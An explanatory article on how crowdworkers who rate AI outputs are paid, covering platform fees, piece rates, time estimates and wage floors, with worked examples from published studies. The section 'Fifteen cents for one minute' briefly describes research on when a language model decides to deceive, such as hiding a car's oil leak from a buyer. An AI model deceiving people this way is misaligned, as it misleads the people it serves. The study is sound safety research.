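# Paying crowdworkers to annotate AI model outputs: item prices, time estimates and wage floors

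## What are crowdworkers paid to do with model outputs, and why by the item?

Annotating model outputs means rating, comparing or labelling the text, images or actions that an AI model produces. Companies and researchers use these judgements to improve the model or evaluate it. Much of this work goes to crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks from an online platform, usually without an employment contract. The requester is the researcher or company that posts and pays for the tasks. An item is one unit of work with its own price, such as one comparison of two answers. A piece rate is pay per completed item, regardless of how long the item takes.

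### Three typical jobs

Some crowdworkers compare model outputs. For example, a worker might read a tenant's question about getting a deposit back and two answers a model has written. The worker might then choose a curt, correct answer over a long, friendly one that gets the legal deadline wrong, tick "slightly better" and type a sentence explaining why. Prolific, a platform where academics and AI companies recruit people for paid online tasks, tests some of its members on this skill. Its *Participants skilled at AI tasks* describes an assessment in which candidates use a set of criteria to choose the best of several AI answers and justify their choice.

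When rating against a rubric, workers check an answer against a written list of criteria, often with points attached, instead of giving an overall verdict. For example, if the model had to plan a dinner for six people, one of whom is allergic to nuts, the rubric might give five points for a menu without nuts, two for quantities that feed six and one for a shopping list. The worker decides whether the answer earns each. Writing the rubric is also paid work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on the data company Mercor, describes an out-of-work writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on such a project. They invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and then listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours. On her next project, Katya rated real users' conversations with a chatbot on points such as whether it followed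 instructions and used a suitable tone.

In the third job, the worker marks a passage in a model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. It might correctly convert 85 minutes to an hour and 25 minutes, then add wrongly and get 11:15. The worker highlights the step where the mistake first appears (the addition, since the right answer is 11:05) and labels it an arithmetic error. Fact-checking tasks are similar, but the worker highlights a false statement and supplies a reference that contradicts it. The time per item is hard to predict. A worker may spot an error in the second line at once, but has to read all forty steps of a correct chain to confirm that it contains no errors.

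The best-known use of these labels is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects many comparisons, trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjusts the first model so that its answers score well on that prediction. Developers also use labels to test models. If crowdworkers prefer the new version of a chatbot to the old one in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the developer has a rough measure of progress. A newer use is to check an automatic judge, an AI model that grades other models' answers, used because human grading is slow and expensive. The requester has people label a sample of the same answers and counts how often the judge agrees with them.

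Human judgement matters most where no automatic test exists. A computer can check whether code runs, but as 凤凰网 points out, there is no such objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what a good one looks like.

### The path of one item

For about two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, was an obvious place for a researcher to have people judge answers like those two to the tenant. Most of the research on crowdworkers' pay was done there.

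The researcher wrote instructions, set a reward, decided how many workers should judge the pair and how long each had to finish, and posted the task as a "HIT", Amazon's abbreviation for Human Intelligence Task. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required requesters who paid in advance to deposit enough to cover both the rewards and Amazon's fee. Requesters could also restrict who saw the task, for example to "Masters", workers Amazon had selected using statistical models of their past performance. Workers could not apply for that status, according to Amazon's *FAQs*.

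A worker who qualified found the task in a list and pressed a button to accept it, which started a timer. If the timer ran out, the task went back to the list for somebody else to take. Only submitted work could earn a reward, so the first worker was paid nothing for the time they had spent.

After a worker submitted a task, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it. Approval released the reward, and if the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically at the end of that period. Rejection cancelled the payment. The agreement allowed rejection only for "good cause", but Amazon disclaimed any responsibility for disputes between workers and requesters, so a worker who disagreed could do little except write to the requester. Rights in the work passed to the requester as soon as the worker had performed it, and the agreement has no clause returning them if the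 work is rejected, so a requester could refuse to pay for a label and still own it.

In *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advised requesters to reject only submissions that plainly showed no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for errors caused by unclear instructions. It added that most workers are very protective of their approval rating. A rejection could lose a worker more than the reward, because Amazon used requesters' approval rates, among other data, to select its Masters. A worker who lost ten cents could therefore also have less work to choose from the next month. Prolific goes further and removes people who collect too many rejections.

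New workers could not withdraw approved rewards until ten days after their first submission. After that, Amazon transferred earnings every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days, to a US bank account or an Amazon gift card. Some workers outside the United States could choose only the gift card.

Amazon's *Pricing* listed a fee of 20 percent on top of the reward, plus another 20 percent for tasks assigned to ten or more workers. If our researcher offered 50 cents per verdict and wanted three verdicts, the workers received $1.50 in total and Amazon received 30 cents. For ten verdicts, the workers received $5 and Amazon received $2.

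Prolific works similarly. The requester posts a "study" containing one item or a batch, sets a single reward for completing it, and filters the platform's members by background or tested skill. The requester can then approve a submission, reject it, or ask the worker to "return" it, which withdraws it without pay or penalty. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, the system approves the work automatically if the requester hasn't acted within 21 days. Prolific's fee is higher than Amazon's basic rate was. *What is your pricing?* lists it as a third of the reward for universities and non-profits and about 43 percent for companies, so a company pays $100 for workers to receive $70. Prolific also has a wage floor of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12, whereas Mechanical Turk let requesters decide how much to pay.

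### Why the piece rate became normal

Mechanical Turk grew out of a tool Amazon had built for itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that the tool distributed work that was simple for people but hard to automate among many people at once, and that Jeff Bezos decided to sell the method to other companies. These customers paid for each finished task.

Amazon's sales page told businesses that a "pay-per-task model" would significantly lower their costs, spare them the overhead of hiring and managing temporary staff, and let them expand or shrink a workforce at will. This was a sales pitch, and it presented workers mainly as an expense that the buyer could avoid. The offer was understandably attractive to researchers. Someone with a grant of $1,000 who needs 1,500 labels at 50 cents knows before posting anything that $750 will go to workers and $150 to Amazon. Paying by the item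 also lets requesters count completed work instead of trusting workers to report their hours. Requesters have no good way of watching a stranger at home, and cannot easily tell twenty minutes of careful reading from five minutes of reading and a fifteen-minute break.

Paying by the item puts the risk of a slow task on the worker. Prolific illustrates the hourly rate with a study that pays £3 and that the researcher expects to take 20 minutes, which comes to £9 an hour. If the study takes 30 minutes, the worker still receives £3, and the rate falls to £6 an hour. An employer paying £9 an hour would have paid £4.50 for that half hour, so the piece rate shifts £1.50 of unexpected cost from the researcher to the worker.

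Paying by the item also lets workers gain from finishing quickly. Someone who finishes in 15 minutes earns at a rate of £12 an hour, and experienced workers may well prefer a system that rewards their speed. But workers can't control much of what slows them down, such as muddled instructions, a page that loads badly, or model answers three times as long as the requester expected. The requester could fix all of these, but has no financial reason to notice them under a piece rate.

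Prolific sets the maximum time allowed for a study based on the requester's estimate, and does not charge the requester for workers who exceed that maximum. An estimate that is too low therefore reduces workers' hourly pay and also gives them less time to finish before they lose the payment entirely.

Rejection puts the whole reward at risk instead of part of it. Krystal Kauffman, who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job and later became an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems the group dealt with. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that workers bore the platform's risks but had little power over its rules. This is a campaigner's account and gives no figure for how often mass rejections happened, but the rules described above permitted them. Kauffman also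 says the work offered real flexibility, which mattered because illness had made it necessary to work from home at a time when few employers offered that.

The platforms' terms class most crowdworkers as independent contractors, whom most minimum-wage laws do not cover. Silberman and Irani (2016) explain in *Operating an Employer Reputation System* that workers on Mechanical Turk had to agree to that status, and therefore to having no entitlement to a minimum wage.

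### The market in December 2026

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in November 2005, closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026 and shut it down permanently on 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject submitted work, after which the system would approve the rest, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this count was not recent and that nobody outside the company knows how many workers were still active.

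Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an "assessment". The platform had been declining for years as rivals arrived and Amazon put less into improving it. It also had trouble guaranteeing that humans did the work. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46 percent of its workers were using AI models to complete their tasks, a problem for anyone paying for human opinions of an AI model.

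Demand for labels has continued. Prolific, which counts more than 200,000 active participants, still offers an open marketplace that an academic can use in an afternoon. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, AI laboratories tend to go to specialised suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which provide vetted experts for difficult judgements. Mercor, a recruiting start-up that turned to training data, has become one of the largest of these firms. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

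These firms often advertise an hourly rate, whereas Mechanical Turk showed a price per task, and the rates vary widely. The lowest are for ordinary work on Prolific, where a requester may offer as little as $8 an hour. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor promised copywriting from $45 an hour. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports October 2026 listings of up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys, with an average of $110 at Mercor. It gives no source for these figures, but bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also found rates of $150 an hour or more for professionals. Rates also vary by supplier. On 4 December, the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for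 work in the same broad category of law, medicine and finance.

An advertised hourly rate pays only for the hours a firm chooses to offer, which may be few. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $133 per contractor, or little more than an hour's work at $110 an hour. The two figures come from different reports and the estimate is rough, but it fits what happened to Katya, whose first project stopped after two days and was cancelled within about a week after that. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and found a median of $15 an hour, well below the advertised rates.

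The better-paid work has not brought ordinary employment either. Julián Posada, a sociologist who studies Venezuelans labeling data on platforms that pay by the task, argues in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that similar gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. Researchers who need a few thousand comparisons and can't afford to hire lawyers to annotate them still usually pay a fixed reward, which they set in advance by guessing how long a worker will take.

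## How does an estimate of time become a price per item and an hourly rate?

Two formulas connect time and pay. A requester who has chosen an hourly wage and estimated how long an item takes uses this one to set the price:

price per item = target hourly wage × minutes per item ÷ 60

Anyone who knows the price and the time can turn it round to find the wage:

hourly rate = price per item × 60 ÷ minutes per item

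For example, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had an AI model rate the strength of evidence in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They paid 35 people on Prolific $16 an hour to check the ratings. A task took 11.2 minutes on average, so the first formula gives a price of 16 × 11.2 ÷ 60 = $2.99 per task. The second formula converts $2.99 for 11.2 minutes back to $16 an hour.

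That will happen with any numbers, because the two formulas are the same equation. A requester who wants to pay $12 an hour and guesses that a comparison takes two minutes will set a price of 40 cents, and can then report that 40 cents for two minutes is $12 an hour. This is correct arithmetic, but it says nothing about what workers earned. For that, the requester needs the minutes people really took:

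actual hourly rate = target hourly wage × estimated minutes ÷ actual minutes

If the work takes 25 percent longer than estimated, the hourly rate falls by 20 percent. If it takes twice as long, the rate halves.

### Fifteen cents for one minute

When items are short, a few seconds per item can determine whether the pay meets a wage floor. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied when a language model commits to deceiving someone. They put models in situations where deception would be useful, such as selling a used car with a known oil leak, and looked for the sentence in the model's written reasoning after which a deceptive ending became much more likely. They then tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could see the same turning point. In one task, workers read a short piece of reasoning and predicted what the model would do. In the other, they read a full block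 of reasoning and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear.

Both tasks paid $0.15 per example. The pilot suggested that an example took about one minute, so the hourly rate was 0.15 × 60 ÷ 1, or $9. Merrill and Srivastava note that this is more than the US federal minimum wage, which is $7.25. (Whether that is the right floor for a crowdworker is a separate question.)

| Time per example | Hourly rate at $0.15 |
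|---|---|
| 45 seconds | $12.00 |
| 60 seconds | $9.00 |
| 75 seconds | $7.20 |
| 90 seconds | $6.00 |
| 120 seconds | $4.50 |

Dividing the price per item by the wage floor gives the longest average time that still meets the floor. Here, 0.15 × 60 ÷ 7.25 is 1.24 minutes, or about 74.5 seconds. The pay would therefore still meet the minimum wage if items took 14 seconds longer than the estimated minute, but not if they took 15 seconds longer. "About one minute" is not precise enough to show whether the pay meets the minimum wage. If it means one minute to the nearest half minute, the average could be anywhere from 45 to 75 seconds, and the pay from $12 to $7.20 an hour.

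One minute may also not have been right for both tasks. The traces in the dataset (the models' written reasoning) average between about 400 and 965 words, depending on the model. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 1.6 minutes for 400 words and nearly four for 965. At 15 cents an item, that is about $5.50 and $2.30 an hour. The blocks that workers saw may have been shorter than these averages, so this doesn't show that the second task paid less than the minimum wage. But this quick check is a reason to time the two tasks separately.

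An average also hides differences between workers. Suppose a requester pays 15 cents per example, and one worker takes 40 seconds per example while another takes 80. Their average time is one minute, which gives a rate of $9 an hour, but the faster worker earns $13.50 an hour and the slower one $6.75. A requester who wants nearly everyone to reach the floor has to base the price on a slow worker's time, so fast workers will earn well above the floor.

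### Where the minutes come from

The cheapest way to estimate the time is for researchers to time themselves on a few items. The estimate will usually be too low, because they wrote the instructions and don't need to read them, and they may already know the answers. For example, a researcher who planted a wrong legal deadline in one of the two replies to the tenant will find it faster than a crowdworker would.

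Even a careful team can misjudge how long a task will take before anyone has tried it. Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026), in *From Variance to Invariance*, asked economics students to mark the causes of inflation mentioned in news articles and to link each cause to its effect. The researchers first estimated 10 minutes per article, but in the pilot each article took about 15.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless used ten minutes per document for markup when they calculated pay for the main study. They paid each of four students €912.60 to classify 488 documents, at an expected four minutes each, and to mark up 104 of them. The students had short-term contracts and were not crowdworkers, but a fixed sum for a fixed number of documents works like a piece rate. The expected time was 488 × 4 + 104 × 10 = 2,992 minutes, or just under 50 hours, which gives the reported rate of €18.30 an hour. With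 the pilot's 15 minutes per document for markup, the total rises to 3,512 minutes, or 58.5 hours, and the rate falls to €15.59. The university's standard rate for student assistants with a bachelor's degree was €15.21, so the extra pay meant to make the work attractive would be €3.09 an hour under the ten-minute estimate and €0.38 under the 15-minute one.

After the pilot, Huang and colleagues added software that highlighted likely passages. The students said it made the work easier, so ten minutes may have become realistic. But €18.30 is still a forecast based on expected times. The 50 hours also cover only the documents, not the group discussions in which the students compared their readings.

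A pilot is better than a guess because it times other people doing the real task, but its estimate can still be too high or too low. People in a pilot are new to the work and may speed up later, which makes the estimate too high. It can be too low if the researcher tests the task on short, clean examples, or if the first people to take it are experienced workers who do everything quickly. Breaks can also distort the mean in a small pilot. If nine people take one minute each and a tenth takes a break with the page open for ten minutes, the mean is 114 seconds. The median is still 60 seconds, but it would also be 60 if the tenth person had really needed ten minutes.

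Some requesters calculate the time from the length of the text. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, compared GPT-4 with Mechanical Turk workers at labelling the parts of scientific abstracts, such as the background, the method and the findings. They wanted to pay $10 an hour. They divided the length of each abstract by 250 words a minute, a published average for reading on a screen, rounded up to a whole minute, and applied this formula:

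price = $0.05 + $0.17 × estimated minutes

Seventeen cents a minute is $10.20 an hour. The extra five cents per item raises the hourly rate most on short items. A one-minute abstract paid $0.22, or $13.20 an hour, and a two-minute abstract paid $0.39, or $11.70 an hour. These two prices covered 99 percent of the tasks.

The method's advantage is that it pays more for long items than for short ones, whereas a single price would give workers a lower hourly rate on the long ones. Its weakness is that it counts only reading time. The average abstract had about 16 segments, and workers had to choose a label for each. Three seconds per label would add 48 seconds. Rounding up and the extra five cents make up for some of this, but they don't depend on the number of labels. A requester could fix that by adding a few seconds for every decision the worker has to make.

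A time estimate based on reading speed can also be too high, because people skim. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had workers on Prolific compare answers to search questions, some written by people and some by an AI model. Each questionnaire had 15 pairs of answers, each judged on seven qualities, such as how easy it was to follow. The 30 answers averaged about 240 words, so reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, not counting time for the judgements. Workers finished the whole questionnaire in 25 minutes on average. At $5.50 per questionnaire, they earned $13.20 an hour, whereas the estimate from reading speed would have put the hourly rate below $11.50. Gienapp and colleagues did use reading speed to reject questionnaires completed in under ten minutes, or 20 seconds per answer, on the grounds that nobody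 could have read enough of the text in that time.

He and colleagues checked their prices against two other time estimates. A biomedical expert on the team took 96 seconds per abstract, and an earlier project called SOLVENT had reported a median of 1.3 minutes (78 seconds) for Mechanical Turk workers. The average payment was 30.3 cents per abstract, which works out to $11.36 an hour using the expert's time and $13.98 using the SOLVENT time. The pricing formula assumed an average of about 89 seconds, which gives roughly $12.20 an hour. He and colleagues concluded that their workers earned more than $10 an hour.

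The three estimates agree fairly well, but none of them measures how long the study's 415 workers took. At 30.3 cents, pay drops below $10 an hour once an abstract takes more than 109 seconds, only 13 seconds longer than the expert needed. The expert had helped design the labels and had spent a long time working through difficult cases, so a newcomer could easily be that much slower. But an expert may also be slower than a crowdworker, for example when writing the answer key used to mark everyone else's work. The published time came from another project with its own abstracts and instructions, and because it is a median, half of that project's workers took longer.

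The best figure is the time people take during the main study, though it isn't available when the original price is set. Gienapp and colleagues measured this time for a second group, hired through the freelancing site Upwork to write answers of about 250 words from a set of search results. They paid $2.50 per answer, and the average working time was 10 minutes and 22 seconds. They report this as $14.40 an hour. The exact figure is slightly higher. 22 seconds is 0.37 of a minute, so the hourly rate is 2.50 × 60 ÷ 10.37, or $14.47. Entering 10:22 into a calculator as 10.22, an easy mistake, gives $14.68.

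### What a whole project costs

The price of an item is only the start of the budget. Most projects need several people to judge each item, some of the work will turn out to be unusable, and the platform charges a fee on everything, including the pilot:

total cost = (items × labels per item × price ÷ share of labels kept + pilot pay) × (1 + platform fee)

Suppose a researcher wants three labels for each of 500 pairs of answers, expects each label to take two minutes and aims to pay $12 an hour. The price per label is therefore 40 cents. The researcher expects to discard a fifth of the labels but will still pay for them, so getting 1,500 usable labels means buying 1,875. A pilot adds another 50. Amazon scheduled Mechanical Turk to close on 30 September 2026, so the researcher uses Prolific, which charges universities a fee of a third of the reward.

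| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Usable labels | 1,500 × $0.40 | $600.00 |
| Discarded labels | 375 × $0.40 | $150.00 |
| Pilot | 50 × $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Platform fee | $770 ÷ 3 | $256.67 |
| Total | | $1,026.67 |

Each usable label costs 68 cents, although the worker who made it received 40 cents. A company would pay about $1,100 for the same work because Prolific charges companies a higher fee.

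If a verdict really takes two and a half minutes, the price should be 50 cents and the total rises by $257 to $1,283. The researcher who would pay the extra money also makes the time estimate. Requesters don't necessarily lie about the time, but one with $1,100 to spend has a reason to stop looking once they find a method that gives an estimate of two minutes.

Very small studies can be cheap. Merrill and Srivastava paid workers $150 for 1,000 labels, five for each of 200 examples. Amazon's standard fee would have added $30.

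He and colleagues had 40 workers label each abstract, 20 for each of two versions of the task, so Amazon charged its higher fee of 40 percent. Workers received $12.10 per abstract in total and Amazon received $4.84, so 200 abstracts cost about $3,388. Workers first had to pass a qualification task that paid $1. He and colleagues admitted 800 of those who passed, so they paid at least $800 before the fee, and only 415 people went on to label anything. Paying for the test was fair to the workers, but it added about a third to the $2,420 that workers received for the labels.

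The final bill can be well above the workers' pay, as it was in the study by Gienapp and colleagues. Their comparisons filled about 451 questionnaires at $5.50 each, or about $2,480 in pay. The total was $3,672.54, including the pilot, fees and tax, which is 48 percent more. The gap was smaller for the written answers. They collected 903 at $2.50 each, or $2,257.50 in pay, and spent $2,610.32 in all. They commissioned 86 answers again because the originals looked like spam or the work of an AI writing tool, and they paid for some of the answers they discarded.

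Discarded work can add more to the price per item than any other extra cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid 41 people on Prolific who described themselves as skilled in English to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one particular person or nobody in particular. Each worker classified 48 comments in about an hour, at £15 an hour. Hartmann put the cost at $40.98 per 100 examples but used the work of only 18 of the 41 in the final comparison. Since all 41 were paid, the cost per 100 usable examples was 40.98 × 41 ÷ 18, or about $93.

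Even that figure is probably too low, because it seems to exclude Prolific's fee. Paying £15 for 48 comments works out to £31.25 per 100, which matches $40.98 at an exchange rate of $1.31 to the pound, with nothing added for the fee. Adding a third for the fee would bring the cost to about $124 per 100 usable examples.

However, Hartmann's selection rule makes the waste look worse than it would be in most projects. To imitate a researcher picking the best student assistants, Hartmann removed everyone who scored below chance on comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. This rule removes at least half of the annotators even if all of them work carefully. The first step removed only about eight of the 48 annotators (41 crowdworkers and seven local students). Stopping there would have raised the cost of a usable example by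 about a fifth, whereas the full rule more than doubled it.

The rule also affects the comparison between the two groups. The students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, and Hartmann concludes that they were cheaper than the crowdworkers per usable example. But the same selection kept only two of the seven students. Including the cost of discarded work, as was done for the crowdworkers, gives 68.75 × 7 ÷ 2, or about $241 per 100 usable examples. Seven people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the students are cheaper only if the cost of discarded work is counted for the crowdworkers alone. Hartmann also calculates the cost per 100 correct answers, by which the crowdworkers were cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13. That is a fair measure of value for someone who has an answer key, but most requesters pay for labels because they don't have one.

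A requester can avoid paying for discarded work by rejecting it. He et al. instead approved every submission, then barred workers whose labels looked poor from later batches. In one version of the task, they got better results by dropping all the labels from 82 of the 216 workers, whom they had already paid. Hartmann also paid everyone. Rejecting the 23 unused submissions, if Prolific had allowed it, would have saved about £345 before fees but left 23 people unpaid for an hour's work.

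## How wrong are the time estimates, and how can pay be corrected?

Requesters' time estimates are often wrong by enough to halve the hourly rate. *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) tested these estimates on Mechanical Turk, where 259 workers completed 736 tasks of 19 types. The requesters aimed to pay $15 an hour, about twice the US federal minimum wage. The hourly rate missed that target by $7.80 on average, and 68 percent of the tasks paid too little.

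A task that pays $7.80 an hour less than intended takes slightly more than twice as long as the requester expected, while one that pays $7.80 more takes about two-thirds of the expected time. The test was fairly small, with about 39 completions per type of task and fewer than three per worker, so the times came mostly from people new to the work. Many research projects also use each worker only briefly.

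Requesters tend to underestimate how long a task takes because they already know it. Psychologists have found that people who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it, even when warned about this. People also tend to underestimate how long a job will take even when they know that similar jobs overran, so a requester whose last three projects took longer than estimated may still believe the estimate for the fourth.

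Timing other people first can also produce a wrong estimate, and the error can go in the other direction. *Fair Compensation of Crowdsourcing Work* (Salminen, Kamel and colleagues, 2022) analysed three surveys on Prolific in which every worker received the same reward. The researchers had estimated the time from pilots and aimed to pay roughly the UK minimum wage.

| Survey | Estimated minutes | Mean minutes | Median minutes | Reward | Workers below the minimum wage |
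|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 5.65 | 5.15 | £2.24 | 0 of 123 |
| Second | 15 | 16.48 | 12.33 | £2.00 | 61 of 143 |
| Third | 25 | 19.37 | 15.29 | £3.50 | 23 of 97 |

The first survey took little more than a third of the estimated time, so the researchers paid £276 for work that would have cost £103 at the minimum wage. Over all three surveys, 279 of the 363 workers (76.9 percent) earned more than the minimum wage, though the paper's abstract gives 76.5 percent. Flat rewards look generous in these totals largely because of the first survey. In the other two, 35 percent of workers earned less than the minimum.

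Some of that underpayment occurred because the price was too low even for workers who met the time estimate. The second survey paid £2 for an estimated 15 minutes, or £8 an hour, when the minimum wage was £8.72. Someone who finished in 14 minutes still earned less than the minimum wage.

The third survey better shows what happens when workers' speeds differ. The researchers paid 24 percent more in total than the minimum wage required, yet almost a quarter of the workers earned less than it. The fastest took six minutes and the slowest 69. All of them had passed the attention checks, so the slow ones weren't just careless. Age and gender made no clear difference to completion times across the surveys, but Americans took about five minutes longer than Britons. A better time estimate would have raised or lowered everyone's reward together, so the slowest workers would still have earned far less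 per hour than the fastest.

### Which clock to use

All these figures depend on how the requester measures time. A platform's clock normally runs from when a worker accepts a task until they submit it, so it includes reading instructions and waiting for pages to load, as well as breaks for phone calls or lunch. *MTurk and Prolific*, a Purdue University psychology lab's guide to running online experiments, advises against showing workers a study's median hourly rate because the recorded time is usually longer than the time people spend on the experiment. The guide gives no measurements to support this, and hiding the rate also removes a useful warning about slow studies.

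A timer that runs only while the task page is active excludes breaks, but it also excludes work done elsewhere. If a fact-checker opens a reference in another tab, the timer misses the difficult part of the task. If it also stops when the mouse is still, it undercounts the time people spend reading carefully.

Timing only the items also leaves out some of the work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), workers on Prolific labeled quotations from community discussions, most of them with suggestions from an AI model. The seven groups averaged between 54 and 91 seconds per quotation, with an overall average of about 75 seconds. At that speed, the 20 quotations and two test questions each worker saw would take about 27.5 minutes, but the whole task took 35 minutes on average. The other seven or eight minutes presumably went on the instructions, the label definitions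 (which workers had to read for at least three minutes) and a final questionnaire. A requester who paid only for the time spent on quotations and test questions would leave about a fifth of the work unpaid.

The requester can also ask workers how long they took. Workers know when they took a break and when they were reading in another tab, but they have to estimate the minutes and may have a financial reason to estimate high. In the Fair Work test, self-reports were a median of 38 percent above observed time. Whiting and colleagues describe the two measures as close, but paying $15 per reported hour would work out to $20.70 per observed hour. That error is still smaller than the requesters' average of $7.80, and it favours the worker. Some of the extra time may have been real work that the observation missed.

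A requester who is unsure which clock to use can record both the platform's time and the active time. The true working time will usually lie between them, and asking workers about breaks can help explain a large gap. None of these clocks includes the time workers spend looking for tasks.

### Which average to use

The requester then has to turn a list of times into one price. Prolific uses the median to calculate a study's hourly rate, so that a few long breaks don't distort it. But if each worker does the task once, a price that meets the wage floor at the median time leaves half of them below the floor.

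The mean completion time is usually higher than the median, because times can't fall below zero but a few people take three or four times as long as the rest. In the three surveys, the mean was 10, 34 and 27 percent higher.

Averaging workers' hourly rates can make the pay look better than it was, because a fast worker's rate counts as much as that of a slow worker who spent far longer on the task. For the second survey, Salminen and colleagues calculated each worker's hourly rate and averaged the results, which gave £9.85, comfortably above the minimum wage. But £2 for a mean time of 16.48 minutes is only £7.28 per hour worked. For example, suppose two people each receive £2, and one takes six minutes while the other takes 40. Their hourly rates are £20 and £3, which average £11.50, but together they earned £4 for 46 minutes of work, or £5.22 an hour.

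Bonuses can have a similar effect. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) describes a Prolific experiment that paid £3 for an estimated 25 minutes, or £7.20 an hour. The estimate came from test runs with student assistants. Half the participants would also receive a bonus, so the paper puts average earnings at £13.20 an hour, above the £9 that Prolific recommends. Those figures imply a £5 bonus, so half would earn £19.20 an hour and the other half £7.20. If the experiment took 30 minutes, as the original version did, those without a bonus would earn £6 an hour, exactly Prolific's minimum.

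When a worker labels many items, say 300 comparisons, the quick and slow ones average out, so the worker's hourly pay depends on their mean time per item. If most comparisons take two minutes but some take six, a price based on the median time will underpay everyone who works at a typical speed. Labeling more items doesn't average out differences between workers, because a slow reader is slow on every item. The requester should therefore calculate each worker's mean time per item, then decide how slow a worker the price should cover.

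The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, is a convenient way to estimate what that costs. Its spread is called σ (sigma). The Salminen surveys had spreads equivalent to a σ of about 0.4 to 0.6. When σ is 0.5:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = median × 1.13

time that nine in ten workers meet = median × e^(1.28σ) = median × 1.90

The table compares six ways of setting pay, assuming a median time of two minutes, a wage floor of $12 an hour and one item per worker.

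| How the requester sets the pay | Average pay per label | Workers below $12 an hour | Hourly rate at the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | $0.40 | 50% | $12.00 |
| Mean time | $0.45 | 41% | $13.50 |
| Time that nine in ten meet | $0.76 | 10% | $22.80 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | $1.18 | 1.5% | $35.40 |
| Median time, plus individual top-ups | $0.51 | None | $12.00 |
| Each worker's exact time | $0.45 | None | $12.00 |

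Salminen and colleagues suggest adding three standard deviations to the mean completion time when a platform doesn't let requesters change the pay afterwards. This protects nearly everyone but is expensive. In their third survey, it would have raised the reward from £3.50 to £7.79 and the total to £756, whereas paying the minimum wage for the exact time worked would have cost £273. The person who took 69 minutes would still have earned less than the minimum wage.

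Individual top-ups cost less than raising the price for everyone because the extra money goes only to workers who need it. A single price that covers nine workers in ten costs 76 cents per label, whereas topping up the slow workers covers everybody for an average of 51 cents. This calculation assumes that the recorded times are accurate and that workers don't slow down once time affects their pay.

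### Changing the price after a pilot

The simplest way to correct pay is to run a small batch, time it and change the price. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, tried this on Mechanical Turk. In each task, workers read ten short social media comments and chose from a list of 88 emotions the one each writer had felt. The researchers wanted to pay at least $7.25 an hour. After trying ten tasks themselves, they estimated 90 seconds per task and set the reward at $0.20, or $8 an hour.

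Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues then posted a tenth of the data as a pilot. The median time was about 130 seconds, so workers were earning about $5.54 an hour. The researchers noted that the task took longer for people without prior context, and raised the reward to $0.32, which should have paid $8.86 an hour. In the main study, median pay was only $7.48 an hour, which implies a median time of 154 seconds. Their original estimate was 64 seconds below that, and the pilot's was 24 seconds below.

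They concluded that they had met their goal of paying the minimum wage, but median pay exceeded it by only 23 cents, so close to half the tasks probably paid less than the minimum. They suggest that some tasks had harder comments than others and that some workers were faster. Either could make a pilot misleading, so the price needs some margin above the pilot's estimate. A price of 38 cents would have produced the $8.86 they expected.

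The pilot was still worth running because it corrected most of the error and showed that the software let people submit incomplete tasks, which the researchers' rules then marked as invalid. Workers who were worried about rejections wrote to the researchers. A higher price helps only people who do the task later, so those who did the pilot at $5.54 an hour need a separate payment.

A pilot also has to use the same version of the task as the main study. When Schroeder and colleagues showed workers an AI model's suggested labels, the average time per quotation rose from 54 seconds to between 66 and 91, depending on the model and how the suggestions appeared. The workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain some of the increase. A price per quotation that pays $12 an hour without suggestions would pay about $7.15 an hour in the slowest group with suggestions.

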